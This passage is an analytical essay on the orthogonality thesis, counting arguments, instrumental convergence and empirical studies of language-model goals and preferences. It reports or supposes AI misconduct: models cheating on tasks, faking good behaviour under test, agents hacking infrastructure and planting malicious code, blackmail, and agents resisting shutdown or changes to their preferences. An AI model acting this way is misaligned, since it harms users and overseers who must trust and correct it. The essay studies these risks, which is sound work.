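Almost all of these get nearly every new sum wrong, yet the network learned to answer new sums. The counting argument also implies that larger networks will generalise worse, since they have more ways to go wrong, but they usually generalise better.

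Training can produce bad networks, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did little better than chance on the others. Their internal settings were also quite similar to those of the good network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new examples. Ordinary training therefore found a good solution even though there were bad ones all around it.

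Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each of their six faces equally often. If we applied the rule to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to end up balanced on their corners. We could also divide the future into "disaster" and "no disaster" and give each a 50% chance.

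Gyges compares the counting argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that a random string of amino acids has almost no chance of forming a working protein, and conclude that proteins can't have evolved. But evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins we use to see red and green, for instance, are about 96% alike. Developers also start from existing systems and train new ones on data that people produced, so they aren't drawing at random from the space of possible minds.

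Gyges thinks a counting argument is the real source of the pessimism at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares describes an AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Gyges argues that such confidence makes sense only for someone comparing the sizes of two sets. The confidence could also come from a detailed account of how training goes wrong, but some critics don't think the book has one. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never offer a theory that data could refute.

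MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like "the field's current technical understanding or methods", and it considers such an AI "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Because the forecast is limited to AI built this way, the evidence for it has to be about current training methods.

### Why good generalisation may not be enough

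The comparison with overfitting shows that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities. It gives much less reason to think that training will produce the motive developers want. Overfitted networks perform badly in new situations, but a schemer could perform well in them. Networks that generalise well stay *capable* in new situations, and a capable system could be using its abilities for almost any purpose.

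In the addition example, the 992 sums point clearly to one simple rule, the one the researchers wanted, but the data about an AI's motives may fit several simple rules. Suppose that training the village AI strongly favours simple goals, and so leaves only two possibilities. The AI wants either every village to thrive or the villages its developers visit to thrive. Both goals lead to perfect behaviour in the five villages the developers visited. If training is twice as likely to produce the second goal, the chance that the AI wants all ten villages to thrive is only 1/3. The forecast is still poor even though the bias towards simplicity has removed 30 of the 32 goals, including many bad ones.

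Researchers have seen something similar in simple game-playing agents. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek the keys themselves. In a level with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where trees were common, and kept chopping as fast as it could in places where this destroyed the forest.

Researchers could also detect overfitting by testing the network on examples they had kept out of training, and they changed their methods if it failed. It is much harder to test what an AI would do with a real chance to seize power, and an AI that recognised the test might behave well because it was being tested.

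Counting possible goals also has some merit as a starting point. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that friendly goals would get a tiny share of the probability on almost any measure, unless someone deliberately built a lot of specific information into the measure. The essay's author replied that most DNA sequences that would produce a creature as clever as a mouse would not give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Training also adds a lot of specific information. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to find a training process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

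The author accepts that counting arguments give some evidence, but less the further they are from how people really train AI. This seems more reasonable than saying they give none. If we knew only that an AI was very intelligent, the rarity of friendly goals would be a good reason to worry. But we usually know much more, including who trained the AI, what data they used and how it has behaved, and those facts should soon matter more than the count.

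### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

The argument also depends on which goals count as bad. If an AI is safe only when it wants exactly the future that people want, very few goals are safe. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this standard is too high.

He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training could leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards, and that this would be a serious problem in an AI trying as hard as it could to bring about some long-term future. But he thinks developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motive for this is a refusal to take harmful opportunities such as escaping or seizing power. An AI could refuse for reasons no human would have, and it needs to refuse only in situations where it actually gets the opportunity,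 not in every imaginable one.

In the village example, suppose nobody will ever put the AI in charge of two of the untested villages. What it wants for those two no longer matters, so 4 of the 32 goals are safe instead of 1. Even if all the goals are equally likely, the chance that the AI has a safe one rises from 3% to 12.5%.

Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would make. He sees no reason why strange drives that produce good behaviour in today's models couldn't also do so in more powerful ones.

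Carlsmith names several problems that this doesn't solve. An AI that refuses to break certain rules but also cares about a long-term goal may find a harmful plan that the rules don't cover. It might also fake good behaviour during training. Strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on alien drives to make AI systems cleverer than us turn down power, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. His argument widens the range of motives that could be safe, but it doesn't establish that developers will produce an AI with any of them.

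### Measuring what training favours

Arguments about which motives training favours have mostly been informal. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to make them quantitative. They ask which training pressures make some traits more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, can be used to measure those pressures, and they tested it on several training set-ups.

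The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An AI that seeks reward works out what will earn a high score and does that, whether or not the developers wanted it.

An example with invented numbers shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, such as checking its working in maths problems. It also has a general disposition to work out what the grader wants, which starts with a thousandth of the influence of each habit. Training lasts for 20 rounds, and each round doubles the influence of any habit or disposition that would have helped in that round.

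If all 20 rounds are maths problems, the maths habit and the general disposition both double 20 times, so the habit stays 1,000 times as strong. If every round is a different kind of task, each habit doubles only once, from 1,000 to 2,000. The disposition doubles 20 times, from 1 to 1,048,576, and ends up more than 500 times as strong as any habit. Real training mainly strengthens the patterns a model uses, so a rare disposition would probably grow more slowly at first. But *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with another simplified mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

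So the developers might not solve the village problem by visiting more villages. Visiting all ten would rule out any goal that neglects some of them, but it might also strengthen a wish to please the developers wherever they go. That wish would lead to different behaviour once they stopped visiting.

The evidence that real models become reward-seekers is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of it in OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Further experiments can settle this kind of disagreement.

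### Bostrom's three ways of predicting an AI's goals

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want or do.

The first relies on the designers' skill, and requires knowing who they are, what they want and how good their methods are. Developers of current models can't write a goal directly into a neural network, so they reward behaviour and hope that the right motive develops. The agent that hoarded keys is a small example of how that can fail.

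Another way to predict an AI's motives is to look at what it inherits from humans. Bostrom considered a detailed digital copy of a person's brain, which might keep that person's motives even after being made much more intelligent. He warned that copying or enhancing the brain could easily corrupt those motives.

Language models may inherit something from the people whose writing they learn from, even though they aren't copies of anyone's brain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its account of this the persona selection model. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and so becomes able to simulate many characters, real and fictional. The assistant that users talk to is one of those characters. This could explain why assistants often seem to express emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

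This is a reason to expect language models to be more human-like than a mind drawn at random, but a weaker reason to expect them to be good, since human writing includes many murderers, frauds and scheming robots. Later training could also change the character, or change what the system does without changing how it sounds.

The last way is to use instrumental convergence and ask which means would be useful for almost any goal. Bostrom thinks this method works better as an agent becomes more intelligent, because the agent is more likely to notice what would help it. The agent needn't feel any urge to pursue these means. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

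### Whether simple goals turned out to be easier

In 2012, Bostrom guessed that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. This seemed reasonable at the time, because a programmer could write down what it means to calculate pi but not everything that people care about.

For the most capable general systems, the guess now looks mostly wrong. Developers found that they could get human-like dispositions, or at least a good imitation of them, by training a model on huge amounts of human writing, without first defining kindness or curiosity. It would probably be harder to train an equally capable general system that cared only about pi. Gyges similarly argues that because every method that currently works needs so much data, it would be difficult to build an intelligent system without giving it a lot of information about people and what they value.

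The guess has been more accurate for narrow systems. A chess program can have a simple objective, and giving it a full set of human values would be far harder. But a simple reward doesn't always produce the corresponding simple goal, as the agent with the keys showed.

Bostrom could also reply that a model can have a human-like manner without having human-like values. It may express sympathy because sympathetic people do so in its training data, while something else determines what it does when the stakes are high. Developers may also rely more and more on reinforcement learning with simple scores, which could gradually wear away what the model learned from human writing. But anyone who forecasts simple, inhuman goals today needs an argument of that kind, not just the assumption that simple goals are the easiest to build.

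### What else a forecast of catastrophe needs

Even if an AI's goals are bad, catastrophe doesn't follow automatically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out an influential argument by Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
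3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The orthogonality thesis is relevant mainly to the third premise, and supports only a small part of it. It doesn't establish how hard it is to align an agent by means other than making it more intelligent, and it has no bearing on incentives, power or whether people could regain control.

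The argument works only if all six premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone could therefore find every premise likely and still think such a catastrophe probably won't happen, though a 26% chance of losing control of the world would be alarming.

MIRI's argument has fewer steps. It holds that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely behave as if it had goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. Only the step about wrong goals has much to do with orthogonality, and calling such goals "very likely" is a much stronger claim than the thesis, which is only that they are possible.

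### Whether badly aligned agents would seek power

Thorstad focuses on instrumental convergence, which people use to defend Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. He points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals to the conclusion that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. But money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

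The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own. Many people want a pay rise, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling it unappealing.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone to get them to drink it. An AI would do that only if it gave far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or valued something else so much that it outweighed this harm. Thorstad doesn't think that examples like the agent with the keys show misalignment this severe, because they involve very simple systems.

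He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused. The refusal suggests that a modern system won't necessarily take a badly worded goal literally, but it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, since o3 could tell METR that cheating was not what the user wanted and still cheat.

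Thorstad's other target is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that, in a certain mathematical sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can end up either switched off or in one of three other states, which it can reach only by staying on. Four different values can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

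This is another counting argument, and Thorstad shows that it can also support the opposite conclusion. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three states outside it, the best state will be in Dreamland in 97% of the possible rankings of the states. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there.

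If Turner's supporters accept this, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make AI safe. They could object that a sensible agent would regard 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad thinks that is a good reply, but it means we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach. The original count would then be a poor reason to expect an agent to resist being switched off. He adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them.

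There is still a good case for instrumental convergence that doesn't involve counting. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't enter Dreamland, because there are no real paperclips there. As Bostrom argues, an agent with a goal for the future will usually have some reason to survive to pursue it, even if it places no value on its own survival. This applies to the large class of goals that concern the outside world over a long period and for which more resources are always useful.

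The bank example also depends on Thorstad's other values. He refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and the worry is that an AI may not. An agent whose goals give no weight to people has no such reason to stop at a modest amount of power. It might still stop because it feared punishment or could get what it wanted by trading, but those reasons would weaken as it became more powerful than everyone else.

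In his fourth premise, Carlsmith also claims only that some misaligned agents will seek power, while Thorstad attacks the stronger claim that a wide range of them would. If companies deployed 100 independently trained agents and each had a 1% chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real systems are often copies of one another or come from similar training, so their behavior wouldn't be independent. A single agent that tried might also fail, perhaps because many others were helping people stop it.

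Thorstad is right that neither orthogonality nor a theorem about most reward functions shows that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power. The defence works for agents with a particular kind of goal and little else to restrain them. Like the counting argument, it does not show whether training will produce such agents.

### When a forecast of benign AI is used as a refutation

Critics of the thesis can make the opposite mistake by treating a forecast about future AI systems as a refutation. They might argue that future systems will be benign because AI systems learn from human writing, developers train them to be helpful and most of them behave well. The forecast may be correct, but it doesn't show that a harmful system is impossible, just as the rarity of airliner crashes doesn't show that an airliner can't crash.

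Gyges mostly avoids this mistake, calling the thesis in its basic form "basically inoffensive" but objecting to the conclusion that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Belrose and Pope are less careful about a related point. They think that once we reject the principle of indifference, there is "very little reason left to worry" that AI systems will scheme. But if the counting argument fails, we lose only one reason to expect bad goals, and we still need evidence that training produces good ones.

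A forecast that AI will be benign needs its own premises. Developers must want their systems to be safe, their methods must instil the right motives and not just good behaviour in tests, and those motives must last when the systems become more capable or face situations nobody prepared them for. Good behaviour today is better evidence for some of these premises than for others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

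If developers manage to make highly intelligent systems kind, their success may be evidence for the thesis, because it would suggest that an AI's goals depend on how people train it and not just on how intelligent it is. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to explain why nobody could use similar methods to train an equally intelligent system to be cruel.

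## Whether trained models have goals apart from their abilities

The orthogonality thesis is about agents with final goals, and it isn't obvious that a language model is one. A planner with a replaceable goal stores that goal separately, but a language model's knowledge, skills and habits all depend on the same billions of numbers, called weights.

Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the words people wrote more likely. Later training, which rewards whole answers, adjusts the same weights.

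A model learns facts and values from the same text in the same way. It learns to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and something like "wrong" after "Killing innocent people is", because that is how people usually finish those sentences. Perhaps, then, the model's intelligence could not have been combined with just any values.

### The argument that intelligence needs values

The example about killing comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, in which Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". His argument relies on the frame problem, which is that no agent can check everything that might matter to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰,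 possible answers, which is too many for any computer to score.

An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks its values tell it what to ignore. Pain, hunger and fear direct an animal's attention to whatever could help or harm it. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values in the process. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A very clever model asked to maximise paperclip production might invent new materials, but he puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero. If a developer forced the model to care only about paperclips, it would lose the values that had narrowed its search, and the frame problem would return.

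But chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games, and their only goal is to win. They need a sense of which positions are promising, and some have acquired it just by playing against themselves. Heylighen could reply that the real world is far more open than a chessboard, so an agent needs a much broader sense of what matters, and human writing may be the best source of it. Even so, the same sense of relevance can serve very different aims. For example, a fraudster and an honest financial adviser will both notice that a client has just inherited a house.

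A probability of zero is also hard to reconcile with Heylighen's own worries. He imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss with incriminating evidence it has found. He thinks developers can train models not to do such things, but they would hardly need to if training on human writing had already ruled out such plans.

Heylighen also argues that language models have no goals of their own. He says living things have a drive because they must constantly work to stay alive, whereas a model takes its goals from its users and has only "acquired preferences". If he is right, language models can't be counterexamples to a thesis about agents with final goals. A model that writes equally good slogans for a vegan campaign and a butcher's shop is using the same abilities for opposite ends, which fits the thesis.

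Even if values and abilities are thoroughly entangled in every language model, the possibility claim could still be true, because things that one agent learns together can occur separately in other agents. A child in Glasgow learns English and a Glaswegian accent together, from the same people, but a child in Texas can become just as fluent with a different accent. The frame problem shows only that an intelligent agent with inhuman values would need some way to tell what is relevant to its goal.

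### Taylor's view that the two are partly connected

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thinks an agent's goals depend partly on its intelligence. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects both Yudkowsky's no-extra-difficulty claim and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She expects agents' values to change as they become more intelligent, but not to become the same. For example, an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about mathematical beauty, but even mathematicians vary in how much they care about it.

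Taylor's main model is logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities approach 1 for statements that can be proved. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, they could settle almost anywhere, though the procedure still adjusts them to fit the probabilities it assigns to other statements. Taylor suspects that reflection similarly changes agents' values without leading every agent to the same ones.

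She also points out that different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and minds getting soaked ten times as much as carrying an umbrella. Bob thinks the chance is 50%, but minds getting soaked only four times as much as carrying one. If carrying an umbrella costs each of them 1 unit of annoyance, the expected cost of going without is

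Ann: 0.2 × 10 = 2

Bob: 0.5 × 4 = 2

Two people may both take an umbrella even if one hates rain more than the other, and someone who watched them leave couldn't tell which one. Researchers have the same difficulty with a language model, because its choices are much easier to observe than whatever produces them.

One commenter replied that at least the weak thesis survives Taylor's arguments, because some course of learning should be able to give an arbitrarily intelligent agent any coherent goal that fits the real world. Taylor seems to accept something close to this, since one of her reasons for rejecting diagonality is that agents like paperclip maximisers seem possible. Another commenter argued that if a goal depends on an unanswerable mathematical question, the difficulty comes from the goal itself, which Yudkowsky's claim already allows for.

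Taylor's view is useful as a warning to forecasters not to assume that an AI's goals will stay fixed while everything else about it changes, but they can't use it to predict how much the goals will change. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees from diagonal, and a commenter guesses 60, but she admits it is unclear what such a number would measure.

### How fully models use their abilities

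A model could fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that made full use of its measuring ability would average 16.2 cm. If the model's towers actually average 15.9 cm, it has gained 0.9 cm of a possible 1.2 cm over random picking, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

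The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, running each task 30 times. Besides building a tall tower, the models had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. To estimate each ability, the researchers also tested the models on the separate parts of these tasks, such as measuring one block with an unreliable ruler.

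Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse, but encouragement didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait.

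GPT-4o could follow a building plan almost perfectly when that was its only job, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the plan. A trained model can therefore have an ability without fully using it, even though both the ability and its use depend on the same weights. But the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to give short answers, which could lead it to stop measuring early. A low score could mean that the model was following another aim or had no firm aim.

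### Whether preferences become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that no prompt had supplied. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated this for many pairs, in both orders, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

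P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

A single ranking can't describe a model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The utility functions also predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

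Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The more capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Students who use the same textbook will agree more the better they have learned it, whatever the book contains. So capability and preferences can be related among existing models without either one determining the other, and the pattern need not support the idea that intelligence leads to particular values.

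The researchers also changed the preferences of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open-ended answers that matched its top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Further training can therefore change a model's stated preferences while largely preserving the link between its rankings and its answers.

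*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, because merely stating a preference has no consequences for a model. Again, the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. They were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would typically choose the most popular type of question over the least popular 97% of the time.

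These preferences are hard to explain as simple copies of what training rewards, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, so a model that picks the shorter list may have no wish to avoid boredom.

Preferences can also form a tidy ranking and still be inconsistent. If someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should accept £10 as fair compensation for swapping the lamp for the clock. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for numerical judgements like these and found that no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. However, the models were judging a person's preferences, so the result is better evidence about how they handle numbers than about any goals of their own.

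### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

People usually make more effort for something they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. A fitted ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so these models had coherent preferences in the sense that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

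The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The researchers ran similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt:

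| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. A plain request for more effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Their entries were worse when the prize would fund a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring where the money would go.

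So a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. This is a serious problem for the view that the rankings are final goals. The result doesn't prove that the models had no goals, because they may have recognised the sponsor as fictional, or their training may have taught them to work equally well whoever benefits. Preferences might also affect what a model chooses to do more than how well it does it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results, and found that the preferences implied by those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

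### Whether mistakes point towards a wrong goal

If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this happens as tasks get harder, or whether the mistakes become more random. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose someone wants a room at 20°C. A steady but faulty controller sets it to 23°C every day, while an erratic one sets it to 23°C on half the days and 17°C on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 9. The steady controller's error is all bias, because it is always three degrees too high, while the erratic controller's is all variance, because its settings average 20°C. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the steady controller scores 0 and the erratic one scores 1.

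They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were no more consistent and perhaps less so, though this trend was noisy.

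Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

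The essay *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments leave this conclusion open. It focuses on the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the extra variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this connection and partly control for it by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more inconsistent, but a model might reason longer because it is already confused.

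More fundamentally, these errors don't reliably reveal a model's goals. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that the results would not justify predictions about future alignment even if they had come out the other way. Consistent errors needn't come from a wrong goal, since a student who always gives the wrong date for a battle may just have misremembered it. Varied actions can also serve a single goal. A chess player who opens differently in every game is still trying to win, and an AI that wanted power might try persuasion in one situation and theft in another.

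The experiments give a reason to doubt that larger models will automatically become steadier in pursuing goals. This is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found, because consistently ranking a kayak above a parrot is much easier than staying on course through hundreds of actions. Developers can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* attempts at a question, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*. They note that averaging is often impractical for an AI acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

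### What "the model's goal" can mean

Suppose a model usually recommends the train when people ask how to get from London to Paris. Saying that its goal is to get people onto trains could mean several things.

The model may have only a trained disposition, a tendency to recommend trains in conversations like those in its training. A disposition can be strong and predictable without involving any plan. If the railway closed, the model might recommend a plane and never mention trains again. The experiments by Mazeika's and Wang's teams give good evidence of dispositions like this.

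The enthusiasm for trains might instead belong to a character the model is playing, as Anthropic's persona selection model would suggest. If so, the enthusiasm should disappear when a user asks the model to write as an airline salesman. While the model plays a character, it may plan cleverly for whatever that character wants. The competition entries fit this explanation fairly well, since calling a model "world-class" improved its work and offering it a preferred outcome didn't.

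A model with a stable aim of promoting trains would keep that aim when its role changed. It would slip complaints about airport queues into the salesman's speech, and if the user deleted them, it would find another way to promote trains. It would also work harder when more train journeys depended on the result. Of these meanings, a stable aim is the closest to a final goal in Bostrom's sense. These experiments neither establish nor rule out that a model has such an aim. To find one, researchers would have to change the role, block the model's usual methods and see whether it still worked towards the same result.

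The boundaries between dispositions, temporary roles and stable aims are not sharp, because enough training could turn a disposition into a stable aim or make one character appear in almost every conversation. If current models have only dispositions and temporary roles, they are neither examples of the orthogonality thesis nor counterexamples to it. They could still be dangerous. A model with access to a real bank account could ruin someone while playing a ruthless trader, even if the trader's goals vanished when the conversation ended.

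## How capability and conduct vary together in current AI models

Some people argue that current AI systems refute the orthogonality thesis, because the most capable models are also among the best behaved. Others argue that current systems prove it, because some models cheat, lie to users and break into computers.

Examples from 2026 support both the view that more capable models behave better and the view that they don't. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and describes it as "our most aligned model". Transformer, a newsletter about AI, quotes the company's claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by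 Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Some of the models tried to create fake online identities or slip malicious code into an open-source project.

The possibility claim allows for capable, well-behaved models, so the existence of one doesn't refute it. A capable model that misbehaves doesn't prove the claim either. The misbehaviour may come from excessive effort to finish a task rather than from a bad final goal, and one example is weak evidence that almost every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Current models are better evidence about the likelihood and no-correlation claims, although the causes of their behaviour are hard to determine.

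### Larger models and human moral judgements

Some of the best evidence that capability and moral judgement go together comes from studies based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. People in 233 countries made 40 million decisions about whom such a car should spare. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put similar dilemmas to 52 models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended this to 75 model configurations, ranging from 270 million to about 1 trillion parameters.

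The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are people or pets, and how many would die. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much changing it alters the chance that a model spares one side. People score about 0.6 for preferring humans to pets, which means that replacing a pet with a human raises the chance of sparing that side by about 60 percentage points on average. The distance between a model and the human average is then

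D = √(Σ (model's score − human score)²), added up over the nine factors

GPT-4o, for example, scored about 0.9 for preferring humans to pets, while people scored 0.6. It scored just over 0.5 for preferring pedestrians to passengers, while people scored 0.1. Those two differences alone put GPT-4o at a distance of about √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from people.

Takemoto found that distance tends to fall as the number of parameters, *S*, rises:

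D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to the human average, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. Size accounted for about half the variation between models, and the larger models also differed less from one another. Ahmad and Takemoto had found a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance among open models.

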